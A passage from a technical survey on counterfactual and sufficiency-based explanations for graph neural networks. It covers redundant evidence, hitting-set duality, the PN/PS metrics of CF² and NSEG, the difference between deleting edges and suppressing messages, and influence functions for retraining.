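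Additivity can fail badly, as in an idealised benzene detector that scores 1 if all six carbons are present and 0 otherwise. Removing any one carbon lowers the score by 1, so the single effects sum to 6, but removing the whole ring also lowers the score by only 1. Each of the 15 pairs has a removal interaction of −1, so correcting for pairs makes the estimate worse, at 6 − 15 = −9. The estimate reaches the true value of 1 only after further corrections for groups of three, four, five and six.

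These measurements concern masked nodes. Muschalik and colleagues represent an absent node by replacing its features with the average over the graph and leaving its edges in place. Deleting edges could produce different interactions.

Computing interactions exactly normally requires running the model on every subset of nodes, or about a billion runs for a molecule with 30 atoms. GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs for one such molecule. In an L-layer GNN with linear pooling and output layers, a group of nodes can interact only if it fits inside the L-step neighbourhood of some node, so the method can skip all other groups.

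This limit also makes some effects additive. If two nodes are more than 2L steps apart (six in a three-layer GNN), no node has both in its neighbourhood, so the effects of masking them on the logit add exactly. The same holds for edges so far apart that no node's vector depends on both. Even then, two distant copies of a motif may each be enough for the prediction, because a flip depends on the class boundary as well as the drop in the logit. Additivity helps less in node classification, because everything that affects the target node lies in its own neighbourhood.

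The guarantee depends on the readout. Muschalik and colleagues trained two GCNs on Mutagenicity, one with a linear readout and one with a small neural network as the readout. The two performed similarly, but the second had interactions between atoms that did not all lie in one neighbourhood.

It also applies to logits, not probabilities. Suppose an intact graph has a logit of 4 in a two-class model, and removing either of two distant edges lowers the logit by 2.5. Either removal lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.82, a drop of about 0.16. Adding the two drops predicts a probability of 0.65 and no flip. But removing both edges lowers the logit to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the prediction flips. Single removal effects should therefore be measured in logits if they are to be combined, although deletion fidelity usually uses probabilities.

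For larger graphs, Heidari and Rabusseau train a substitute model that takes little compute to run and predicts the GNN's output for any subset of nodes. Its structure mirrors the input graph and limits how much information passes between neighbouring nodes, so it works best when interactions are mostly local. On molecules, its Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact values after as few as 50 runs of the GNN. They describe the method for nodes but say the same construction works for edges. Such a substitute can suggest sets of edges worth removing together, and one run of the real GNN on the edited graph then measures their joint effect.

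## Redundant evidence: why a sufficient subgraph can be removed without effect

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look for a subgraph that is enough by itself for the GNN to make its original prediction. Whether the GNN still makes that prediction after the subgraph is deleted depends on how the evidence in the subgraph combines with the evidence in the rest of the graph.

Write v(S) for the class score when the GNN receives only the edges in a set S, E for the set of all edges, and ∅ for the empty set. The score after deleting S is then v(E∖S). In an additive model, every edge adds a fixed amount to v(∅). If the edges in S add s in total and the remaining edges add r, then

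v(S) = v(∅) + s, v(E∖S) = v(∅) + r, v(E) = v(∅) + s + r,

and therefore

v(E∖S) = v(E) − v(S) + v(∅).

So the higher S scores alone, the lower the remainder scores. Suppose the score is a logit, the GNN predicts "yes" above 0, and the logit is 3 for the intact graph and −1 for a graph without edges. If S alone scores 2.5, deleting it leaves 3 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the prediction flips. If S alone scores 0.5, it is still sufficient, but deleting it leaves 1.5 and the prediction stays "yes". In the second case, S and the remainder are both sufficient, which is possible even in an additive model because sufficiency only requires a score above the threshold.

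### Parts that reinforce or replace each other

In most GNNs, the value of an edge depends on which other edges are present. A score is supermodular if, for any two sets of edges A and B,

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B),

which means that edges reinforce each other. It is submodular if the inequality always points the other way, which means that edges can partly replace each other. Now let A be S and let B be the remainder. They have no edge in common and together make up the whole graph, so

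- v(E∖S) ≤ v(E) − v(S) + v(∅) if the score is supermodular;
- v(E∖S) ≥ v(E) − v(S) + v(∅) if the score is submodular.

If the score is supermodular, deleting S lowers it by at least v(S) − v(∅). In the example where S alone scores 2.5, the remainder scores at most −0.5, so the prediction has to flip. This case most favors the view that an explainer trained only for sufficiency also finds counterfactuals. If the score is submodular, the remainder scores at least −0.5 and may score as high as the intact graph.

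The coloured toy graph has a submodular score because its caps make the two red edges interchangeable. One red edge alone scores 3, so the additive formula predicts that removing it lowers the score to 6 − 3 + 0 = 3, but the score stays at 6. Unlike convexity, these inequalities don't involve fractional edge weights, so one can test them by running the GNN on subgraphs.

### Two copies of a motif

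Suppose a graph contains two separate houses, A and B, with six edges each. The GNN outputs a score of 1 if the graph contains at least one complete house and 0 otherwise, and it predicts "house" when the score is above 0.5.

| Edges kept | Class score |
|---|---|
| all edges | 1 |
| only house A | 1 |
| all except house A | 1 |
| all except one edge of A and one edge of B | 0 |

House A is a sufficient subgraph, but deleting all six of its edges has no effect because house B is still there. Deleting one edge from each house flips the prediction. There are 6 × 6 = 36 such pairs, and each is a minimal deletion counterfactual. Deleting any single edge has no effect, so a search that always deletes the edge with the largest effect has no basis for choosing its first edge.

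Edges within a house reinforce each other, but either house can substitute for the other, so the score as a whole is neither supermodular nor submodular. The outcome therefore depends on how the explainer divides the graph between S and the remainder. A molecule with two NO2 groups, like the one on which Bajaj and colleagues ran RCExplainer, may have the same structure. If either group alone is enough for the GNN to predict "mutagenic", a counterfactual has to break both.

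### A rule for monotone models

A sufficient subgraph is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A model is monotone if adding edges never lowers the class score or, with three or more classes, the class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. In a monotone model, deleting a set of edges S flips the prediction exactly when S contains at least one edge from every minimal sufficient subgraph.

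To prove this, first suppose that S shares no edges with some minimal sufficient subgraph M. Deleting S leaves M in place, and the other remaining edges cannot lower its score, so the prediction stays the same. Conversely, suppose that deleting S leaves the prediction unchanged. Then the remaining graph is sufficient, and the smallest sufficient subgraph inside it is a minimal one that shares no edges with S.

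In the coloured toy graph, the minimal sufficient subgraphs are each red edge by itself and the green and blue edges together. A deletion that removes at least one edge from each of the three must include both red edges and either the green or the blue one. The minimal deletions that do this are the two minimal deletion counterfactuals found earlier. Deleting a sufficient subgraph therefore flips the prediction only if the graph contains no other sufficient subgraph entirely separate from it.

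Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove a more general result for classifiers that can be written as logical formulas. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. They prove that the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, and vice versa. The theorem builds on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults.

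Ignatiev and colleagues' running example is a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts that the user reads a short item if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, "short and new" guarantees "read", and so does "short and known author". (They list only the first explanation, but their rules imply both.) The length is in both explanations, so changing it alone can alter the prediction. If the item stays short, both the thread and the author have to change, because either one is enough for "read".

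The theorem applies to deletions if we treat each edge as a feature that is either present or absent. The contrastive explanations are then the minimal deletion counterfactuals. In a monotone model, the abductive explanations are the minimal sufficient subgraphs, because adding edges back cannot undo the prediction.

### Edges that count against a class

The rule can fail if some edges lower the class score. Take an additive model in which edges a and b each add 2, edge c subtracts 3, and the GNN predicts "yes" above 0. The intact graph scores 1. Edges a and b are each sufficient alone, so the rule would require deleting both. But deleting only a flips the prediction, because b does not outweigh c and the score falls to 2 − 3 = −1.

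Only half of the rule depends on monotonicity. In any model, a deletion that touches every minimal sufficient subgraph flips the prediction, because if the remaining graph kept the prediction, it would contain a minimal sufficient subgraph that the deletion had missed. Without monotonicity, a deletion can also flip the prediction while leaving some minimal sufficient subgraphs intact. Redundant evidence is therefore less of an obstacle to a flip when the graph also contains evidence against the class.

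In *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao and Zhang (2022) ran GNNExplainer twice on a film review that a GNN had classified as positive. The review's graph has words as nodes and grammatical relations as edges. One run selected "definitely win some hearts" and the other "win academy awards". Both phrases sound positive in isolation, but the reviewer wrote that the film *isn't* going to win any academy awards. Deleting the phrase about hearts would leave the phrase about awards and its negation, so the GNN might well change its prediction, though Zhao and Zhang do not report testing this. They conclude that preserving the predicted label is too weak a requirement to rule out spurious explanations.

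The rule holds under a stricter definition of sufficiency. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) defines a prime implicant explanation as a subgraph M such that every graph between M and the full graph gets the original prediction, and no smaller part of M has this property. With the edges a, b and c, the only such explanation is {a, b}, because the prediction changes when c is present with only one of a and b. Prime implicant explanations are the graph version of abductive explanations, so by duality their minimal hitting sets are the minimal deletion counterfactuals, even without monotonicity. In this example, those counterfactuals are {a} and {b}.

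Deleting a and c together touches {a, b} but leaves b with a score of 2, so the prediction stays "yes". In a non-monotone model, touching every prime implicant explanation guarantees only that deleting some part of S flips the prediction. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls such a set a "weak contrastive explanation", and it may contain features that do not need to change.

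### Trivial and prime implicant explanations

Azzolin and colleagues compare prime implicant explanations with what they call trivial explanations. A trivial explanation is a smallest subgraph that produces the original prediction when the classifier receives only that subgraph. They prove that the training losses of several self-explainable GNNs are minimized exactly when the model outputs trivial explanations, assuming perfect accuracy and a selector that either keeps or drops each edge completely. They expect similar conclusions for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer.

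For tasks in which the label depends on whether a motif is present, every trivial explanation of a positive prediction is also a prime implicant explanation. The motif is therefore sufficient, because it still guarantees the prediction when any other edges are restored, but it is not always necessary. Azzolin and colleagues show this with a classifier that checks only whether a graph has an edge. In a triangle, each edge is a complete explanation, but the prediction flips only after all three are removed.

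Another classifier checks whether every node has an edge. Its trivial explanation for the triangle is again a single edge with its two end nodes, since that subgraph has no isolated node. But if the third node stays in the graph, one edge is not enough, so the prime implicant explanations are the three pairs of edges. Deleting any two edges isolates a node and flips the prediction. The two classifiers therefore have the same trivial explanations but different deletion counterfactuals, so the trivial explanations alone don't determine the counterfactuals.

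Azzolin and colleagues also connect prime implicants to degrees of sufficiency and necessity. They measure sufficiency by randomly changing the graph outside the explanation, and necessity by randomly changing it inside. Sufficiency is at its maximum if and only if the explanation contains a prime implicant. Necessity is above zero if and only if the explanation overlaps every prime implicant. Their appendix proves the "only if" direction of this second claim. The "if" direction follows from the argument above, provided that the random changes include every possible deletion within the explanation.

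These explanations can be very large, and finding them can require checking the classifier on all possible subgraphs. A subgraph can also be the wrong form of explanation. In one of Azzolin and colleagues' synthetic tasks, the label depends on whether a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones. With 40 red nodes and 20 blue ones, deleting any 21 red nodes flips the prediction but deleting 20 does not, so there are about 131 billion minimal counterfactuals. A reader would learn more from the rule "red is at least as common as blue". Azzolin and colleagues add a simple linear model alongside the subgraph-selecting GNN to handle such rules. The combined model reached 100% accuracy on this task, compared with 50% without the linear part.

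### Redundancy in benchmarks

Redundant evidence also affects how researchers grade explanations. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) describes several pitfalls of this kind. In one example, as summarised in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a class depends on the presence of motif A or motif B. If a graph contains both, removing either one does not change the output, so a deletion test gives no credit to an explanation that correctly names one of them. That grade is misleading if the aim is to find what the GNN responds to, but it is right for a counterfactual explanation, because the GNN would have made the same prediction without that motif.

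Redundant evidence also complicates comparing an explanation with a planted motif. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) points out that when several explanations are correct, comparing a method's output with only one of them can make a good method look weak. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, observe that the usual benchmarks contain only one cause of each label. We can therefore infer little from good results on those benchmarks about graphs with two copies of the evidence.

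A single motif can also contain more evidence than the GNN needs, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* lists as another pitfall. For example, a house consists of a square and a triangle that share an edge. Suppose a GNN accepts either shape. Deleting the shared edge breaks both shapes and flips the prediction, but deleting the triangle's other two edges leaves the square intact, so the prediction stays the same. A counterfactual of one edge is possible here because the redundant shapes overlap. If the graph contained two separate houses, deleting a single edge would not flip the prediction.

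*DT+GNN* (2022) shows this inside a trained model by replacing the usual neural layers with decision trees, whose learned rules people can read. On a version of Tree-Cycles, the model identified nodes with two edges and then checked whether a node's neighbours also had two edges. It did not have to trace the whole six-node ring, even though the benchmark counts every ring edge as part of the correct explanation.

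### Methods that require both properties

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, introduced CF², a method that looks for a small subgraph that is both sufficient and a deletion counterfactual. It learns a mask by minimising

(size of the mask) + λ · (α L_f + (1 − α) L_c).

L_f penalises the mask when the kept edges alone don't produce the original class, and L_c penalises it when the edges left after removing them still do. Both losses compare the probability of the original class with that of the most probable other class. L_f is zero when the original class leads by at least 0.5, and L_c is zero when it trails by at least 0.5. With two classes, this means the original class must have a probability of at least 0.75 with the kept edges and at most 0.25 without them. The weight λ balances the two losses against the size of the mask,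 and α, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.6, balances sufficiency against necessity.

The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of explanations whose removal flips the prediction, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share that produce the original prediction on their own. The Mutag₀ dataset is a subset of 2,301 molecules from Mutagenicity in which the mutagenic molecules, and only those, contain a carbon ring with an NO₂ group. The table gives PN and PS in per cent for three-layer GCNs.

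| Dataset | GNNExplainer (PN / PS) | CF-GNNExplainer (PN / PS) | CF² (PN / PS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag₀ | 72 / 97 | 96 / 7 | 97 / 100 |
| NCI1 | 92 / 62 | 97 / 31 | 100 / 64 |
| BA-Shapes | 72 / 46 | 75 / 41 | 77 / 68 |
| Tree-Cycles | 100 / 60 | 100 / 32 | 100 / 82 |

An explanation can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it, and vice versa. On Mutag₀, 97.4% of GNNExplainer's explanations are sufficient but only 71.8% flip the prediction when deleted, so at least 26% are sufficient and can be removed without a flip. At least 89% of CF-GNNExplainer's explanations flip the prediction when deleted but cannot produce it by themselves. This is expected because the method looks for small deletions, and deleting a single edge can be enough to break a motif. CF-GNNExplainer recovered only 39% of the edges in the planted explanations on Mutag₀, compared with 85% for GNNExplainer,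 but a counterfactual does not need to cover the motif.

CF² does very well on Mutag₀, but its explanations average 15 edges in molecules with about 33, and deleting nearly half of a molecule may flip a prediction for reasons unrelated to the motif. Tan and colleagues also found that the harmonic mean of PN and PS ranked the methods in the same order as agreement with the planted motifs did, on all three datasets that have them. They compared only four methods, so this is limited evidence that the score can be used when the true motif is unknown. The harmonic mean also does not show whether the same explanations have both properties. On BA-Shapes, the PN and PS scores for CF² guarantee only that at least 45% of its explanations have both.

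Requiring an explanation to be both sufficient and a deletion counterfactual does not remove the redundancy from the graph. In the example with two houses, the smallest set with both properties consists of one complete house and any one edge of the other, seven edges in all. This set wrongly suggests that the GNN's prediction requires a house and an extra edge. Listing the two houses as alternatives would describe the model better, and the rule for monotone models then gives every deletion that flips the prediction.

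*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* criticises CF² for leaving the balance between the two properties to a tuning parameter. Its own method, NSEG, aims to maximise the probability that both hold at once (PNS). This joint probability is generally unknown, but two events with probabilities p and q must occur together with a probability of at least p + q − 1. NSEG therefore maximises the lower bound

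PNS ≥ max{0, P(prediction changes without the explanation) + P(prediction stays with only the explanation) − 1}.

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, for example, both properties hold together with probability at least 0.7. The bound is exact under a different kind of monotonicity, which excludes cases where the explanation does not produce the original class but its absence does.

For edges, the bound reduces to the class probability on the kept edges minus the average class probability on randomly varied versions of the remainder, so sufficiency and necessity get equal weight. NSEG differs less from CF² here than the criticism suggests, since CF² also weights them equally when α is 0.5, and NSEG still needs tuned penalties for the size and entropy of its masks. The random variation is a more substantial difference, because it makes the method test many graphs without the full explanation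 instead of a single deletion.

NSEG mostly performs well after its masks are thresholded. On BA-Shapes, its explanations were sufficient for 99% of predictions, and removing them flipped 77%. For CF², the figures were 28% and 99%. The two methods performed almost equally on Mutagenicity. The paper ranks methods by the characterization score from *GraphFramEx* (2022), which, like Tan and colleagues' measure, is a harmonic mean of necessity and sufficiency.

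Tree-Cycles is the exception. With fractional masks, NSEG's explanations were both sufficient and necessary for every prediction. After thresholding, they were still sufficient for 94% of predictions, but deleting them changed only 25%. At least 69% were therefore sufficient subgraphs whose removal did not change the predicted class, even though the method had optimised for necessity. The paper attributes this to the thresholding. Redundant evidence in the rest of the graph could also produce these results, as could a GNN that predicts the same class for a node with no edges.

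## What it means to remove an edge or a node

To test whether a deletion flips a prediction, one removes the edges and runs the GNN again. The result can depend on how the edges are removed. Structural deletion takes an edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph's edges, such as node degrees and attention weights. Message suppression keeps the edge in the graph but sets its message to zero.

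Suppose a node has three neighbours, each neighbour sends the number 1, and the node takes the mean. The GNN predicts "yes" when the mean is above 0.5, so it predicts "yes" on the intact graph, where the mean is 1. Deleting two of the edges leaves one neighbour and a mean of 1, so the prediction stays the same. Silencing the same two edges keeps all three neighbours in the mean but sets two of their messages to 0. The mean falls to one third, and the prediction flips.

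Conversely, deleting edges can flip a prediction that silencing leaves unchanged. If the three neighbours send 1, 0 and 0, the prediction is "no". Silencing the two that send 0 changes nothing, but deleting their edges raises the mean to 1 and flips the prediction to "yes". So neither operation is always a stricter test than the other.

This disagreement comes from the choice of removal operation, not from non-convexity. Under message suppression, the first example's mean is (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/3, where the w's are the edge weights. This function is linear, so the edges' effects are additive, the gradients of 1/3 are exact, and suppressing two edges lowers the mean by exactly 2/3. The same gradients give the wrong prediction for structural deletion, because the mean stays at 1 until the last edge is deleted. The three edges are therefore redundant evidence under that operation.

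### When the two operations agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations always give the same output if every layer of the GNN has two properties:

- Adding a message of zero never changes the result of combining the messages. A sum has this property. A mean does not, because the zero counts in the denominator.
- The coefficient that multiplies each message does not depend on which other edges are present.

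The readout must also depend only on the final node vectors. The proof goes layer by layer. Both operations start from the same node features, so the first layer computes the same messages on the remaining edges. Those messages have the same coefficients because of the second property, and the silenced messages have no effect because of the first. Each node therefore gets the same new vector in both cases, and the argument repeats for the next layer.

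GIN has both properties because it takes a sum with coefficients of 1. GCN lacks the second because its coefficients depend on node degrees, and GATv2, a later version of GAT, lacks it because its attention weights must sum to 1 over the neighbourhood. If three neighbours have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first neighbour's edge raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, whereas silencing it leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2.

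The node's own features also matter in a GCN. Suppose the target node has three neighbours with no other edges, and all four nodes start with the number 1. If we count self-loops, the target has degree 4 and each neighbour has degree 2. Each neighbour's message to the target then has a coefficient of 1/√8, or about 0.35, and the target's message to itself has a coefficient of 1/4.

| | Coefficient of a remaining neighbour | Coefficient of the node itself | Total |
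|---|---|---|---|
| intact graph | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.31 |
| two edges deleted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| two edges silenced | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Deletion removes two messages and amplifies what remains. In a larger graph, it also lowers the degree of the node at the other end of each deleted edge, which changes the messages that node sends to its other neighbors.

For layers that add up their messages, Di Mauro and colleagues give an exact formula for the difference at the first layer:

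difference at a node = sum over the remaining edges of (new coefficient − old coefficient) × message.

The removed edges do not appear in it because they contribute nothing under either operation. But a large change in the coefficients does not always produce a large difference. For example, if two remaining messages are 1 and −1 and both coefficients rise by 2, the changes cancel.

To check that the difference can be substantial, the researchers tried every set of removals on a small irregular graph with untrained networks. The largest difference in a logit was 0.605 for GCN, 0.715 for GATv2 and zero for GIN. They also tested GraphSAGE, another common type of layer, using the same weights with two ways of combining messages. The largest difference was zero with a sum and 0.410 with a mean.

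### Where the edge weight enters

Gradients and learned masks both rely on fractional edge weights. Setting a weight to 0 amounts to structural deletion if the weight multiplies the edge before the layer computes degrees or attention, and to message suppression if it multiplies the finished message afterwards.

The choice also changes the influence scores. In the example of the mean, a weight that enters before the normalisation gives

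(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) = 1,

so every gradient is zero. A weight that enters afterwards gives (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/3 and gradients of 1/3. Each set of gradients correctly predicts what happens when two edges go, provided that the user removes them in the matching way.

Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether this match matters in trained networks. They used nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 40 networks, ten with different random seeds at each depth from two to five layers. They ranked edges using integrated gradients, once with the edge weights placed before the normalisation (the structural ranking) and once with the weights after it (the suppression ranking).

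They then tested both rankings with both operations on up to 50 test graphs per network. In each test they removed the top 10% of edges, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, recorded the drop in the logit of the originally predicted class, and computed the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means that removing the top-ranked edges had a larger effect. Comparing the rankings under the same operation separates the quality of a ranking from the severity of the test.

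The nine GIN combinations served as controls. The two operations should agree exactly there, and their logits differed by at most 0.00001. The classifiers for the Tox21 dataset were too poor to support any conclusion about the rankings, which left eight combinations with GCN and three with GATv2.

In 10 of these 11 combinations, the structural ranking did better relative to the other ranking under structural deletion than under message suppression. In nine of those 10, each ranking did better than the other under its matching operation. The table shows three of these nine and the two combinations where this didn't happen. A positive number means that the matching ranking had the larger area.

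| Architecture and dataset | Lead of the structural ranking when edges are deleted | Lead of the suppression ranking when messages are silenced |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, BA-MultiShapes | 1.491 | 1.632 |
| GCN, Mutagenicity | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| GATv2, Mutagenicity | 0.168 | 0.107 |
| GCN, Synth-Dist | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.548 | 0.285 |

These leads can be large. Because the curve runs from 0 to 50% of the edges, an area of 0.892 corresponds to an average logit difference of about 1.8. For GCNs on Mutagenicity, deleting edges by the suppression ranking therefore has a much smaller effect than deleting them by the structural ranking.

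On Synth-Dist, a synthetic task about the distance between two motifs, the suppression ranking did better under both operations, but its lead was much smaller under structural deletion. The overall result on BA-2motifs was unclear because the sum of the two leads was positive for two-layer GCNs and negative for deeper ones.

The results depended somewhat on the measure. When the researchers used the probability instead of the logit, the comparison again depended on the operation in 10 combinations, but not the same 10. When they used the logit of the predicted class relative to the other classes, it depended on the operation in nine.

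The results also depended on whether both directions of an edge were removed together. A GNN treats an undirected edge as two directed ones, and the main experiment ranked and removed these separately, so a "removed" chemical bond could still carry messages one way. When Di Mauro and colleagues grouped the two directions, each ranking did best under its own operation in all 11 combinations. The grouped version is closer to a counterfactual explanation, which concerns the whole bond or friendship.

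The evidence for GNNExplainer is weaker. The researchers took rankings from the version in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs, and tested each ranking with both operations. The area was clearly larger under suppression in five of the 11 combinations and under deletion in two. On BA-2motifs, suppression changed the logit more than deletion did but changed the probability less. When they also trained a structural version of the mask, each version outperformed the other under its own operation in only four combinations.

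One possible reason is that GNNExplainer is unstable. Repeated runs on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings, and in a pilot experiment, even 1,600 training steps did not stabilize them. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory.

They also state several limits of the main experiment. It covers only graph classification, and all three GATv2 combinations involve molecules, so it cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the subject matter. They chose the logit as the main measure after an earlier run that they discarded, so the study was not fully planned in advance. A large area shows that the output is sensitive to the chosen operation, but not that the ranking recovers the true motif.

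The main results measure drops in the score of a fixed class. They do not show how often one operation flips a prediction that the other leaves unchanged, and counterfactual explanations depend on such flips.

### Which operation answers the question

Di Mauro and colleagues think the choice between structural deletion and suppression depends on whether the question concerns the relation itself or only the message it carries. Structural deletion can create impossible molecules, and suppression can produce internal computations that never occurred during training, so the objection about distribution shift applies to both.

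The claim "had this edge been absent, the GNN would have predicted something else" is about the relation the edge represents. If a customer had never made a certain transaction, the bank's graph would not contain that edge, and the GNN would have computed node degrees and attention weights without it. Structural deletion reproduces this situation, but message suppression does not. Suppression is better suited to tracing how information moves through the GNN, such as whether a node's prediction relies on a particular neighbour's messages.

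Lucic and colleagues use structural deletion in CF-GNNExplainer. For a one-layer GCN, the method computes

softmax[ D^(−1/2) (P ⊙ A + I) D^(−1/2) X W ].

Here A is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every edge. P has a 0 for every edge to delete, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. I adds a self-loop to each node, X holds the node features, and W holds the trained weights. The operation is structural because D contains the degrees after the deletion. P acts only on A, so the self-loops remain and each node keeps its own information.

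CF-GNNExplainer adjusts a fractional version of P by gradient descent. At every step it rounds the entries to 0 or 1, runs the original GNN on the resulting graph, and keeps the smallest deletion that has changed the prediction so far. Any counterfactual it returns has therefore been shown to change the prediction under structural deletion.

GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric uses message suppression. According to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*, the library multiplies each finished message by the edge's mask value, which is fixed at 1 for the self-loops that some layers add. In a GCN, the finished message already includes the coefficient based on the original degrees.

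PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* also tests an explanation without removing any edge from the edge list. It computes fidelity by running the model with masks, both for the explanation and for the rest of the graph. For a GCN or GAT, a high score is therefore evidence about the effect of silencing messages rather than removing edges. A fractional mask only weakens the messages.

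How strictly edges are removed can greatly affect the drop in accuracy. In their tests with retraining, Amara and colleagues compared strict removal of the top-ranked edges with a soft version based on edge weights. Accuracy fell by on the order of 0.1 with strict removal and 0.01 with the soft version, although both led to similar conclusions about the explanation methods.

The simplest way to be sure of testing structural deletion is to remove the edge from the input in both directions and run the unmodified model.

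Published descriptions do not always distinguish deleting an edge from blocking its messages. Bajaj and colleagues define fidelity as the drop in confidence on a graph without the explanation's edges, but they describe their experiments as blocking the messages on those edges. The two operations can give different results in GCNs, which they use, so their fidelity results for RCExplainer are less direct evidence about deleting edges than the definition suggests.

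### Deleting a node or zeroing its features

Removing a node is even more ambiguous. It can mean deleting the node together with its edges, deleting only its edges, or keeping the edges and setting the node's features to zero. The table shows how much the results can differ for the row A–B–C, whose nodes start with the numbers 1, 2 and 4. It gives A's number after two rounds of adding neighbours' numbers, and the total over all nodes, which a sum readout would use for graph classification.

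| What happens to B | A's number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 39 |
| its features become zero | 6 | 25 |
| its edges disappear | 1 | 7 |
| the node and its edges disappear | 1 | 5 |

If B's features are set to zero, B no longer contributes its own 2, but it still passes C's number to A and A's number back to A. If the GNN predicted "yes" for A whenever the number was above 5, deleting B would flip the prediction, but zeroing B's features would not.

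Setting a node's features to zero is also not neutral. In a GCN, a node whose features are all zero still counts in its neighbours' degrees. If the first layer has a constant term, the node can send a non-zero message from the second layer on. In a molecule where the features mark the type of atom, a vector of zeros represents an atom of no type, which never appeared in the GNN's training data.

Deleting only a node's edges has the opposite weakness, because in graph classification the readout still includes the node's features even though the node can no longer send or receive messages. *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) examines this effect in tests that remove edges and retrain the model. On data without informative node features, also removing the isolated nodes made no significant difference. On data with such features, accuracy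 could remain high with almost no edges left, because the isolated nodes were still in the graph.

With a mean readout, deleting B's edges in the example leaves an average of 7/3, or about 2.33, over three nodes. Deleting B as well lowers the total from 7 to 5 but raises the average to 5/2, or 2.5, over the two remaining nodes.

These differences affect the evidence for SubgraphX. Yuan and colleagues found that it had high deletion fidelity when they zeroed the features of the selected nodes. Bajaj and colleagues object that the edges of these nodes can still pass messages. When they blocked messages on the explanation's edges instead, SubgraphX's fidelity dropped significantly.

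Removing the explanation's edges is not the more complete removal in every respect, although it is presented that way. When a method selects nodes, the explanation's edges are only those that connect two selected nodes. Edges from a selected node to the rest of the graph remain and can still carry messages, and the selected nodes keep their features.

Suppose SubgraphX selects B and C in the row A–B–C. The only edge between them is B–C, and blocking it lowers A's number from 10 to 6, since B still sends its own number to A. If we instead set both nodes' features to zero, A's number falls to 2. Blocking messages is the weaker intervention here, so we would expect fidelity to fall.

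The result of Bajaj and colleagues therefore shows that a high score from zeroing features is poor evidence that deleting the subgraph's edges would change the prediction, but it does not prove that the original scores were inflated. SubgraphX also chooses its subgraphs by the effect of zeroing features, so testing it with a different operation puts it at a disadvantage, much like the mismatched rankings in the crossed experiment.

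A comparison by Di Mauro and colleagues also suggests this. They compared deleting the edges SubgraphX selected with deleting the same number of GNNExplainer's top-ranked edges. Deleting GNNExplainer's edges flipped clearly more predictions in seven of the nine combinations they completed, by about 7 percentage points for GCNs on Mutagenicity. GNNExplainer's masks suppress messages, so neither method was built for this test, and the researchers do not treat the result as a general ranking.

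PyTorch Geometric handles nodes as the original SubgraphX evaluation did. Its *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.explainer* multiplies the node features by the node mask and leaves the edges unchanged. Masking an atom this way gives the GNN's prediction for a molecule with a blank atom in the same place. To get the prediction for a molecule without the atom, the user has to delete the node and its bonds from the input.

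### Removing an edge from the training data

All the operations so far keep the trained model fixed. Another option is to remove the edge from the training data and retrain the model, so the counterfactual compares the original model with the retrained one. This matters especially for node classification, where a GNN often makes predictions on the same large graph it was trained on. In a citation network, for example, an edge can affect a prediction both by carrying messages and by influencing the model's weights during training.

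The effect of deleting an edge can depend on whether the model is kept fixed or retrained on the edited graph. Suppose a model with a single parameter θ predicts θ times the number of a node's neighbours. Its one training example is a node with three neighbours and a true value of 6, so it learns θ = 2. Deleting one of the node's edges while keeping the model fixed lowers the prediction from 6 to 4. After retraining on the edited graph, θ is 3 and the prediction is 6 again. If a value above 5 means "yes", the edge is a deletion counterfactual for the existing model, but the retrained model would still predict "yes".

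Retraining once for every edge would take far too long on a large graph. Influence functions, a method from robust statistics, estimate the result instead. Let θ* be the parameters that minimise the average loss over N training examples. Now give one example an extra weight of ε, so that training minimises

average loss + ε × (loss on that example).

An extra weight of −1/N removes the example. At the minimum the gradient of this expression is zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to ε shows how the minimum moves. For a removal, the result is

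change in θ* ≈ (1/N) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on the removed example),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by the gradient of any quantity of interest, such as the validation loss, gives the estimated change in that quantity.

For example, let the training data be the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and let the loss on each number y be (θ − y)²/2. The best θ is the mean, 3, and H is 1. The gradient of the loss on the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it changes θ by −1, to 2. The true new mean is 1.5. The predicted change has the right sign but is too small, because the formula is a linear approximation and one example out of three is a large share of the data.

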